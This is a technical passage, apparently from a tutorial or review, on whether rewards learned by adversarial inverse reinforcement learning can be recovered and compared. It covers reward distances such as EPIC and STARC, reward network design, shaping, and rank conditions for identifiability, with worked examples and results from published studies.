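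Suppose both buttons in the two-state example keep the agent in R once it gets there. Shaping the true reward with Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 2 gives 0 for "left" in L, 1.8 for "right" in L, and 0.8 for either button in R. The two rewards are equivalent in this environment, but if the shaped one is stored as a function of state and action, its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.32 over the four possible transitions. The original example avoided this error only because both states led to the same pair of next states.

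A large EPIC distance between two state-action AIRL rewards therefore doesn't prove that they lead to different behaviour. In PointMaze, this effect may have increased the state-action reward's distance from the true reward, but it can't explain why new policies trained on that reward failed. If both runs saved h, the user can check for hidden shaping by comparing f on possible transitions. If f matches, the two versions of g differ only by shaping, as an earlier section showed.

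### What STARC changes

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues introduced, handles hidden shaping correctly because it uses the environment's real transitions. One member of the family, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), chooses any fixed policy, such as a random one, and computes its value function V for each reward. The canonical reward is

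c(r)(s,a) = E[r(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' follows the real transition probabilities. Shaping changes r and V by amounts that cancel, and the average removes next-state redistribution. In the modified example, with a policy that presses each button half the time, both rewards become −0.82 for "left" in L, 0.82 for "right" in L and 0 in R. The user then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

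A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that some pair of policies would produce high regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound is relative to the size of the reward, which can be large even if all policies earn almost the same return.

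Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, which were small enough to compute everything exactly. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. VAL's correlation rose to 0.873 when they measured size and distance with absolute values instead of squares.

Estimates in larger environments can be far off. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated VAL distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71, and the ranking of the test rewards was as expected. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to sampling noise, which can only add to the distance. A user can measure this effect by comparing each learned reward with a shaped copy of itself.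 A distance between two runs is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly larger than the distances from those comparisons.

VAL also requires a value function for each reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing one can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. VAL is the better choice for a small MDP, where this extra work hardly matters. EPIC is a reasonable first check for state-only rewards in a large MDP.

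STARC measures whether two rewards are equivalent under one transition rule, while EPIC is meant to measure equivalence under all of them. In the original two-state example, the true reward and the v = 0 reward have a STARC distance of 0. Their EPIC distance is also 0 if the coverage distribution includes only possible transitions, but it rises to 0.71 if the distribution gives equal weight to impossible ones, such as pressing "left" and arriving in R. The larger distance matters only if the buttons' effects might change.

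### Large changes in output, same behaviour

Another way to compare rewards is to examine what each network responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output depends on each part of its input. They trained their reward networks by regression on the true reward instead of with AIRL.

In one grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in either of two corners. The saliency map suggested that the reward network used only the image after the move. Editing the images then showed that the network gave about 1 whenever no goal block was visible and about 0 when one was. This worked in training because the agent covers the goal block on reaching it.

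When they put goal blocks in both corners, one block always stayed visible. The network's output fell to about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, although the true reward was still 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on these outputs still earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal was still the best option. They note that if some object could remove all the goal blocks, the learned reward would instead lead the agent to that object.

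The results in the Atari game *Seaquest* were less clear. The network responded mostly to the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. A policy trained on the noisy reward scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was already a poor substitute with the display visible, when the two policies scored 712 and 1,746.

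Saliency maps and edited inputs can show that two networks use different information, and can suggest environments in which the networks might behave differently. But these methods can't show that the rewards are inequivalent, because they also respond to changes in reward that don't affect the policy.

### Training a new policy on each reward

The last test is to freeze each reward, train a new policy on it from random starting weights, and compare how the two policies behave. The test should use several seeds and the same γ, λ and training algorithm for both rewards. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) uses this test for AIRL and other adversarial methods, and repeats it after changing the simulation's physics.

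In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm a known reward for its task and used a method based on AIRL to infer a second reward for how the arm should move, such as at a target speed. The learner acquired the desired speed during training. New agents trained on the final reward completed the task every time but didn't move at the desired speed, even with the same task and target. Each expert had 60,000 demonstrations, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure.

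By contrast, all the late checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues tested trained good policies. The retraining algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference, since both Zhang's group and Glazer's used SAC. Whether an AIRL reward can train a new policy seems to depend on the task and the implementation, so users need to test their own rewards.

If a new policy does badly, the cause may be the reward or the training algorithm. The user can find out which by comparing the returns of the new policy and AIRL's original learner under the frozen reward, including any entropy bonus. If the original learner gets a higher return, the algorithm has failed to optimise the reward. If the new policy gets a higher return but behaves unlike the expert, the reward is at fault. Even a correct reward can be hard to optimise. With the wall moved in PointMaze, policies trained on the preference reward scored higher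 (−5.04) than those trained on the true reward (−6.59).

When the true reward is unknown, the user can test each learned reward's policy under the other learned reward. The user first measures how much lower the return under reward 2 is for the policy trained on reward 1 than for the policy trained on reward 2. Dividing this loss by the gap between the second policy's return and a random policy's return, both under reward 2, makes it independent of the reward's scale. The user then repeats the calculation with the rewards swapped. Small losses in both directions mean that the two rewards are interchangeable for training a policy in that environment, even if their plots look very different. They don't show that either reward is the expert's, or that the two would still be interchangeable if the environment changed.

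## Choosing the inputs and size of the reward network

When AIRL runs return different rewards, the user can try simplifying the reward network g by removing an input such as the action, using fewer layers and units, or adding a penalty that favours, for example, rewards with many zeros. Removing an input can prevent the network from representing whole families of shaping terms. Shrinking the network excludes a shaping term only if the smaller network can't represent it. A penalty leaves every reward representable and only picks one from those that fit.

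### How much shaping the network can represent

When the user restricts g to a class of functions, rewards that fit the same soft-optimal expert still differ only by shaping. The remaining ambiguity is therefore the shaping that the class can express.

In the two-state example, we can easily count the free directions, which are the independent ways of changing g that leave the expert's policy optimal.

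| Form of g | Parameters | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Table over states and actions | 4 | 2 |
| Table over states | 2 | 1 (the constant) |
| One weight for being in R, and 0 in L | 1 | 0 |

The only shaping a state-only table can absorb is a constant, and the recovery theorem is based on this fact. A state-only g also fits fewer experts, because the difference in score between two possible next states is γ times their difference in h, whichever state the agent comes from. So no state-only reward fits an expert who presses "right" with probability 0.711 in L but 0.5 in R, whereas the four-parameter table fits any expert who sometimes presses each button.

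This count is rarely exact for neural networks. A network that can closely approximate a shaping term has almost the same freedom as one that can represent it exactly. The loss is then nearly flat in that direction, so the starting weights may still determine the result. The size of h also matters, because g and h can only exchange shaping that both networks can represent. If g is small and h is large, complicated shaping stays in h and does not affect g, the reward the user keeps.

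### Why fewer parameters may not help

A reward of 1 for being in R and a reward of 0.9 for arriving in R each need one weight, and both fit the expert perfectly, so we can't choose between them by simplicity. Shaping the first with Φ equal to 1 in R and 0 in L gives the second. In general, shaping any state-only reward r(s) with Φ = r turns it into γr(s'), so every state-only reward has an equally simple counterpart that depends on the next state.

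Choosing the wrong one of these two rewards is harmless, because both lead to the same policy under any transition rule. But a reward of 0.9 for pressing "right" also needs only one weight, and it gives the same numbers as the arrival reward until the buttons change. If someone swapped the buttons, an agent with either of the first two rewards would press "left" with probability 0.711, while an agent with the button reward would still favour "right".

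The problem also arises with continuous states. Suppose an agent moves along a line with position x and speed u, and its action is an acceleration a. After each step, x' = x + u and u' = u + a. Let γ = 0.9, and let g be a linear function with one weight each for x, u and a. Shaping with Φ = αx + βu changes the reward by

−0.1αx + (0.9α − 0.1β)u + 0.9βa.

This is also linear in x, u and a, so g can represent it for every α and β. The weights on x, u and a can therefore vary in two independent directions without changing the optimal policy. For example, choosing α = 0 and β = 10 turns a reward of u into 9a, and choosing α = −10/9 and β = 0 turns it into x/9. Each of these three rewards has a single nonzero weight, so depending on the run, a reader could conclude that the expert likes being far along the line, likes speed or likes accelerating.

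Removing the action from the network's inputs excludes 9a but not x/9, because the acceleration doesn't affect the position until a step later. This example breaks a condition on the environment that the next section explains.

### The sizes that researchers use

Fu and colleagues used a linear g and a two-layer network for h in their continuous-control experiments. They chose their settings by grid search but didn't report how other sizes performed. A linear g can reward forward speed, but it can't reward staying close to a target speed unless one of its inputs measures the distance from that target.

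Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) later used much larger reward networks in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, running AIRL with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in both g and h. When a g of this size takes both state and action as input, complicated shaping can end up in either g or h.

### The cost of too narrow a class

If the class is too narrow, the classifier can't produce the right score and the learner may fail to match the expert. Fu's group and Luo's group each compared state-action and state-only versions of g in the training environment. The table shows the average return of AIRL's own learner.

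| Study | Task | State-action g | State-only g | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Fu and colleagues | Ant | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Fu and colleagues | Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | Ant | 3,139.4 | 2,719.1 | 2,958.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 4,096.0 | 4,245.5 | 3,930.2 |
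| Luo and colleagues | Hopper | 3,226.3 | 3,245.8 | 3,315.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | Walker2d | 3,400.3 | 2,150.4 | 3,272.1 |

In Fu's half-cheetah experiment, removing the action from the reward network's inputs cut the return by about half. A random policy scored −988.4, so the state-only learner's return was still about two-thirds of the way from the random policy's to the expert's. In Luo's experiment, removing the action did not lower the return on the half-cheetah but lowered it by over a third on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

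Luo's larger g may not be the reason for the better half-cheetah result, because the studies also used different training algorithms and demonstrations. Luo's group trained the policy with PPO and had 8 demonstrations from a deterministic expert, while Fu's group used trust region policy optimisation and 50 demonstrations. A large network also didn't prevent the loss on Walker2d.

These scores measure only how well the learned policy imitates the expert. A user who wants to reuse the reward in a changed environment may accept a lower score from a state-only reward, since state-only rewards transferred much better than state-action rewards in Fu et al.'s experiments.

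### Linear, additive and neural rewards

A class of reward functions can also be too narrow in the shapes it allows. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of reward network inside AIRL: a linear model, a fully connected neural network, and a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves up. An additive model can give the highest reward to a middle range, such as a normal heart rate, while a linear model can only reward higher or lower values.

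They first used a simulator of sepsis patients with 1,440 states and 8 treatment combinations, where they could set the true reward. The reward in their main method depends on the patient's next state. This table gives the results for γ = 0.9, with the return measured under the true reward. The distance is between the learned and true curves after adjusting for scale.

| Reward network | Return, additive true reward | Distance | Return, linear true reward | Distance |
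|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −6.449 | 0.471 | 1.698 | 0.016 |
| Additive | −0.894 | 0.282 | 1.682 | 0.073 |
| Fully connected | −0.947 | – | 1.687 | – |
| Expert | −0.883 | 0 | 1.708 | 0 |

The linear network failed badly when the true reward was additive. When the true reward was linear, all three networks produced good policies, but the linear one recovered the reward most accurately. A narrow class of reward functions helps if it contains the true reward, but even then it isn't reliable. With γ = 0.5, the linear network gave glucose a slope with the wrong sign, although its policy earned almost as much as the expert's.

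The team then applied the method to 9,404 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. The policy from the linear reward matched 74.8 per cent of the doctors' treatments, and the policy from the additive reward matched 74.7 per cent. But as an input increased, one reward often rose while the other fell. The linear reward increased with lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and decreased as patients became more conscious. The additive reward did the reverse, in line with clinical guidelines. Chang and colleagues suggest that a linear model fitted to nonlinear data compensates by flipping the signs of the weights on correlated inputs.

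Matching the doctors' treatments is weak evidence for either reward, because Chang and colleagues also trained the policy to copy the doctors directly. Without this extra training, accuracy with the additive reward fell from 74.7 to 12.9 per cent. The guidelines are a better check, though they describe healthy patients and not what these doctors were trying to achieve. The additive reward also had faults, such as a high reward for a systolic blood pressure of around 200.

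### What is known about size

None of these studies isolates the effect of network size on the reward. Chang and colleagues tried fully connected reward networks with 2 to 5 layers and 32 to 256 units per layer, but only to find a good setting, and gave no results by size. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports how the classifier's regulariser and learning rate affect performance scores, but these scores don't show whether different seeds produce the same reward.

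A user can run the missing experiment on their own task by training g at several sizes, with several seeds per size, while keeping the inputs, h and the demonstrations fixed. If the runs agree on f but not on g, a smaller g helps only if it removes the remaining shaping without making f less accurate. If the runs disagree on f, a smaller g may help when held-out demonstrations show that the classifier is overfitting.

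Averaging g over several runs also reduces the spread. If several versions of g fit the same expert exactly, their average does too, because an average of shaping terms is also a shaping term. The average varies less between batches of runs, but it is no more likely to be the expert's reward.

Luo and colleagues averaged rewards for a different reason, to counter forgetting. They saved the classifier every 5 iterations in a run of 500 and averaged the resulting rewards. In half-cheetah experiments with GAIL, they had found that classifiers from the end of training gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good. Larger ensembles generally worked better. Averaging checkpoints has a drawback with AIRL, because early versions of g contain the correction for differences in visitation frequency, and this correction isn't shaping.

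### Keeping the action but hiding its effects

Removing the action from the reward network's inputs also removes any real preference about actions, such as a preference for saving energy. Luo and colleagues tried to keep these preferences while excluding the shaping. A state-action reward can represent γΦ(s') only if its inputs contain information about the next state, so they built a classifier whose inputs contain as little of that information as possible.

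DARL, a method built on GAIL, encodes the state with one network and the action with another, and gives the classifier only the two codes. Training penalizes the mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much the codes help to predict that state. A user could apply the same idea to AIRL's g.

The facts that predict the next state are often the ones the expert cares about. For example, a runner's current speed helps predict its next position, and it may also be what the expert wants to increase. Luo and colleagues found that too small a penalty left information about the transitions in the codes, while too large a penalty removed useful information. The penalty weights they chose ranged from 0.0003 for the hopper and Walker2d to 1 for the ant. In the hopper's original environment, a weight of zero worked better. The weight would be hard to choose without access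 to the true reward.

### Simplifying a reward after training

A user can also leave the network alone and simplify its output afterwards. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the shaping term that makes a finished reward easiest to read. They represent Φ as a table or a small network and use gradient descent to minimise one of two costs:

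- The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward, |r|. A low cost usually means that many steps have a reward near zero.
- The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next.

They also tried versions of both that replace |x| with log(1 + |x|). The method needs only the outputs of the reward network, so it works with any architecture. The resulting reward is equivalent to the original, although shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise in practice.

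This table shows what these penalties select in the two-state example. All possible steps count equally, as do all pairs of consecutive steps. The squared penalty resembles weight decay on a table of rewards.

| Choice among rewards that fit | L, "left" | L, "right" | R, "left" | R, "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest average size | −0.474 | 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Smallest average square | −0.472 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.472 |
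| Smoothest (up to a constant) | 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.947 |

None of the penalties selects the true reward. The sparsest and smoothest rewards differ only by a constant, and both are highest for staying in R and lowest for staying in L. Counting zeros doesn't identify the true reward either, because six rewards, including the true one, fit the expert and have two zeros each.

The answer also depends on how much weight each step receives. If each step is weighted by how often the expert takes it, the reward with the smallest average size is −0.9 for pressing "left" and 0 for pressing "right". A user who simplifies two rewards to compare them should therefore use the same transitions for both.

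Jenner and Gleave tested the method on two 10 × 10 grids, one with a true reward of 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and one with a true reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised each reward with different shaping terms, one of them random, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from two versions with simple disguises and substantially simplified a third version with a harder disguise.

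It did much worse on learned rewards from the same grids. Rewards learned from preferences stayed noisy, though the goal was sometimes easier to see. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't make them match. Jenner and Gleave conclude that AIRL had probably not learned a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward. Incomplete convergence and rarely visited squares could both produce errors that shaping can't remove.

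The method can help check whether the rewards from two runs differ only by shaping. If they do, minimising the same objective should give the same result for both, provided that the minimum is unique. If the simplified rewards still look different, either the original rewards differ by more than shaping or the search for Φ has failed.

### Priors on how the reward changes over time

Simplicity can also refer to how a reward changes over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies soft-optimal experts who act for a fixed number of steps and whose reward may differ at each step. This makes the ambiguity worse, because the observer can choose a new v at every step. The paper examines two assumptions that reduce this ambiguity.

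Under the sparsity assumption, the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm starts from the last step and finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain, then repeats this on the steps before it. Shehab and colleagues prove that this minimizes the number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

Keeping the reward fixed across steps helps identify it because the expert's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. On the last step of a finite version of the two-state example, an agent with the true reward has no reason to prefer either button, while an agent with the button reward still presses "right" with probability 0.711. If the reward could change at every step, either kind of reward could produce either behaviour. The algorithm can still leave some ambiguity, since it accepts any reward that explains the behaviour over a whole stretch of steps.

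In a 5 × 5 grid world where the reward changed five times over 50 steps, the method found all five changes when it had the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The prior biases the method towards too few changes when data are scarce, and real datasets rarely contain millions of demonstrations.

Under the rank assumption, the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few unknown features. Minimising the number of features directly is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, a convex substitute. It recovered two features, one for a home square and one for a water square, more cleanly than an earlier method. However, the earlier method received far fewer demonstrations because it couldn't handle as many. The researchers also used the true features to align the learned ones before plotting.

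Both methods need known transition probabilities, and neither is a form of AIRL. AIRL assumes that the reward never changes, so counting changes can't help choose between two versions of g that are both fixed over time.

A shorter planning horizon is another possible limit on complexity. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when demonstrations are few, an observer should assume a discount factor γ below the expert's γ₀. They prove that, with high probability, the loss in value from using the resulting policy is at most

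(2R/(1 − γ)²) √(log(|S||Π|/(2δ))/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

Here R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, |S| is the number of states, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Lowering γ reduces the first term, which reflects overfitting, and increases the second, which reflects short-sightedness. Experiments on four tasks, using cross-validation to choose γ, supported the analysis.

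The bound is loose, because with γ₀ = 0.9 and γ = 0.8 the second term alone is 5R, and no policy can lose more than 10R. The argument that a shorter horizon leaves fewer possible policies also works only if the reward is restricted in some way. If g can be any function of state and action, it can make any deterministic policy optimal at every γ by giving a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to the others. A policy that generalises better doesn't imply a more accurate reward, since an observer who assumes the wrong γ infers a different reward even from unlimited data.

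### Can simplicity reveal what someone wants?

So far, the observer has known how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who must infer this as well. It calls the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. With no limits on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, since the planner could produce the same policy for every reward.

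The usual answer would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward, and they argue that this doesn't help. Suppose an expert in the two-state example always presses "right". All of these pairs explain it:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Press "right" whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
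| Choose the highest immediate reward | 1 for "right", 0 for "left" |
| Choose the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "right", 0 for "left" |
| Maximise discounted reward | 1 in R, 0 in L |
| Minimise discounted reward | −1 in R, 0 in L |

They note that every pair determines the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the policy. Each of the first three pairs adds only a few instructions to the policy, so its program is close to the shortest possible. They argue that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be longer. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can barely distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and that observing more behaviour cannot provide them.

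The most obvious objection to this argument is that the realistic account may not be longer. If a person's goals and planning habits produce the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to generate the policy. The first three pairs would then be slightly longer than the realistic account, because they contain the policy and something more. Human psychology and human behaviour are both complicated, so complexity alone doesn't show which program is shorter.

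Another objection is that the argument would rule out too much. A physicist could also describe the world with laws that do nothing and a list of every event, yet simplicity still seems to help physicists find real laws.

A defender can reply that a realistic account has to classify some habits as mistakes, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, and others as preferences, such as paying more for better chocolate. Predicting or generating behaviour doesn't require this distinction. The comparison with physics also fails when the reward's sign is reversed. Two sets of laws that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction, but an agent that maximised the reversed reward would work against the person.

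The objections weaken the claim that the realistic account must be longer. They are weaker against the sign reversal, because a difference of a few instructions may depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their results depend on using a "reasonable" language, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

AIRL avoids the problem by assuming that the expert is a soft-optimal planner with known γ and λ. In the original example, this rules out a constant reward and the reversed true reward, because an expert with the reversed reward would press "right" with probability 0.289 instead of 0.711. But it does not rule out a reward for copying the expert's choices, because the logarithm of the policy also explains the expert's behavior under this planner. Any state-action g that can represent this logarithm may return it, whatever the size of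 g.

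## Finding out whether the reward can be recovered

Even unlimited demonstrations and perfect training can leave the reward undetermined. This depends on how the environment responds to actions and what the user assumes about the reward, so the user can often check whether the reward is recoverable before training AIRL. The simplest case is a single soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward.

### One expert and a state-only reward

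AIRL's recovery theorem requires a property that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. For example, an environment is decomposable if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is, because each state is then linked to all the states that can follow it.

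Cao and colleagues point out that this definition leaves the role of the actions unclear. Suppose there is only one action, and it leads from any state to a random state. All the states are linked, but the expert never has a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about its reward.

Their exact test looks at how the actions differ. When the reward depends only on the state, it cancels out of any comparison between two actions in the same state. For a fixed reference action a₀, the expert's log-odds therefore satisfy

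λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)] v(s').

The observer has to solve these equations for v. Two solutions can differ by any function k of the state whose expected value after the next step is the same for every action. Constant functions always have this property, and Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when no other function has it.

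The test uses a matrix with one column per state and one row for each combination of a state and a non-reference action. Each row holds the next-state probabilities for that action minus those for the reference action. With n states, the reward is recoverable if the matrix has rank n − 1, meaning it has n − 1 independent rows. In the two-state example, with "left" as the reference, both rows are (−1, 1), so the rank is 1 and the reward is recoverable.

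If transitions are deterministic, each nonzero row contains a single 1 and a single −1, for two states that share a predecessor. The function k must then have the same value in both states. The user can therefore draw a line between every pair of states that share a predecessor, and the exact test succeeds if and only if the lines connect all the states, directly or through other states. This shortcut also works with random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcomes as it has possible next states.

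Passing the test means that the expert's policy contains enough information, but AIRL may still fail to extract it. When each button works only 80 per cent of the time, the rows are (−0.6, 0.6) and the test succeeds. Dividing the log-odds of 0.54 by 0.9 × 0.6 gives the correct difference of 1 between the states, whereas AIRL's classifier gave about 0.35. Solving the equations directly is therefore better in a small environment with random transitions.

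The test also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the equations have no solution, the assumption is wrong or the estimates are noisy. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution in that case, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

### An environment that fails the test

In an environment with four states, A1, A2, B1 and B2, the agent chooses between B1 and B2 from either A state, and between A1 and A2 from either B state. The two B states share a predecessor, and so do the two A states, but no state leads to both an A state and a B state. The states therefore form two separate groups, so the matrix has rank 2 instead of the required 3.

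Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The second of these two rewards adds 0.9 to the first in both A states and subtracts 1 in both B states.

| Reward | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1 | 1 |

Under both rewards, the expert chooses B2 over B1 with probability 0.858 and A2 over A1 with probability 0.711. An agent that starts in an A state gains 0.9 on the first step and loses 0.9 × 1 on the second, and every later pair of steps cancels in the same way. An agent that starts in a B state loses 1 in total, whichever actions it takes.

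The agent spends every other step in an A state whatever it chooses, so giving every A state the same bonus can't influence its choices. We can infer from its behaviour how A1 compares with A2 and B1 with B2, but not how the A states compare with the B states. Here the best state is B2 under one reward and A2 under the other.

State-only AIRL can return either reward, because raising g by 0.9 in the A states and lowering it by 1 in the B states leaves f unchanged if h also falls by 1 in the B states. Two perfectly converged runs could therefore return different rewards because they started from different weights. If this has happened, the difference between the two versions of g has one value in all the A states and another in all the B states.

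A grid world where the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step has the same structure, because the agent alternates between black and white squares as on a chessboard. Letting the agent stay in place on even one square links the two colours. Many grid worlds allow this by accident, because an agent that walks into the outer wall stays where it is.

The moving agent from the previous section, with position x and speed u, fails for a related reason. Its next position is x + u whatever acceleration it chooses, so states with different positions never share a predecessor. Shaping by any function of position therefore changes the reward by an amount that depends only on the current state. As a result, a reward for speed and a reward for position could explain the same behaviour even if neither takes the action as an input.

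The problem affects every linear system with fewer independent controls than state variables. In such a system, the states the agent can reach in one step all lie on a line or plane with a fixed direction, and states on different parallel lines or planes are never linked. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, but users of other physical simulators shouldn't assume that theirs are too. By contrast, Cao and colleagues study a system with a single state variable that the action moves directly. In that system, if a quadratic state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant.

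### A rank condition that ignores the actions

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when the expert chooses the actions. They require rank(P − I) = n − 1, where I is the identity matrix.

Their argument considers a recovered reward r + b that leads to the same policy as the true reward r. For some function φ of the state, the error b must satisfy

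b(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) φ(s') − φ(s)

for every action a. Averaging over the expert's actions gives b = (γP − I)φ. They then set b to zero and show that, under their condition, φ approaches a constant as γ approaches 1.

Neither step is sound. The information about the reward comes from requiring the equation to hold for each action separately, and averaging drops that requirement. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so the averaged equation has a solution for every possible b and does not rule out any of them. Setting b to zero assumes the conclusion, because b is the error in the reward.

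The table compares the two tests on five environments, with the required rank in brackets.

| Environment | All states linked? | Rank in exact test | Rank of P − I | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-state example | Yes | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | Yes |
| Two states, one action with a random outcome | Yes | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | No |
| A and B states | No | 2 (3) | 3 (3) | No |
| Three states in a row, three deterministic actions | Yes | 2 (2) | 1 (2) | Yes |
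| Three states in a row, one action with a random outcome | Yes | 0 (2) | 1 (2) | No |

The condition on P holds whenever the agent can get from every state to every other, so the one-action environment and the A and B states satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues say that their condition can't be tested in practice because the dynamics are unknown, but that real environments should easily satisfy it. The reward may not be recoverable even in an environment that does.

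The last two rows use the matrix P offered as a counterexample to decomposability. From the middle state, the agent moves to either end or stays put, each with probability 1/3, and it never leaves an end. If the expert chooses among three deterministic actions, its equal probabilities imply that the three states have equal value, and the reward follows. If there is only one action, the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward. Both environments have the same P, so no test that uses only P can be right about both.

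### Adding a second expert

If the reward may also depend on the action, one expert is never enough, because every choice of v gives a reward that fits. Cao and colleagues show that a second expert with the same reward can resolve this if it has a different discount factor or faces different transitions. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the same reward, so the two formulas must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s') + v₂(s)

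With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown values.

In the two-state example, suppose a second expert has a discount factor of 0.5. The table shows how often each expert would press "right" under three rewards that all fit the first expert.

| Reward | Expert with γ = 0.9 | Expert with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward: 1 in R, 0 in L | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| Button reward: 0.9 for "right" | 0.711 | 0.711 |
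| Reward built from v(L) = 0 and v(R) = 5 | 0.711 | 0.250 |

The less patient expert values reaching R less, so it presses "right" less often under the true reward. The button reward arrives immediately, so patience would not change how often the expert presses "right" under that reward. An observer who sees the less patient expert press "right" with probability 0.622 can recover the true reward up to a constant, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

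*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank test for whether the reward can be recovered from two experts. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a, formed by placing I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side. Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors, and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold their transition probabilities for that action. With n states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. A similar matrix for three experts must have rank 3n − 1.

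Rolland and colleagues show that the condition reduces to the exact test for a state-only reward when the experts differ only in their discount factors. A second discount factor therefore helps in the two-state example but not with the A and B states, where the agent alternates whatever its discount factor.

A second environment helps only if it differs enough from the first. With equal discount factors, each state-action pair whose transitions change adds at most one constraint on v, and the observer needs n − 1 constraints. In a 100-square grid, putting a barrier between two neighbouring squares changes only two pairs, so v still has at least 97 free directions besides the constant. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward in a 100-square grid by changing the amount of random movement throughout the grid from 20 to 40 per cent. They also recovered it by using two discount factors in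 the same grid.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They fitted a reward and a value function to the exact policy for γ = 0.95 by gradient descent, starting from six random initialisations. The fit was almost perfect, but the learned reward was wrong. When they also fitted the policy for γ = 0.25, they consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

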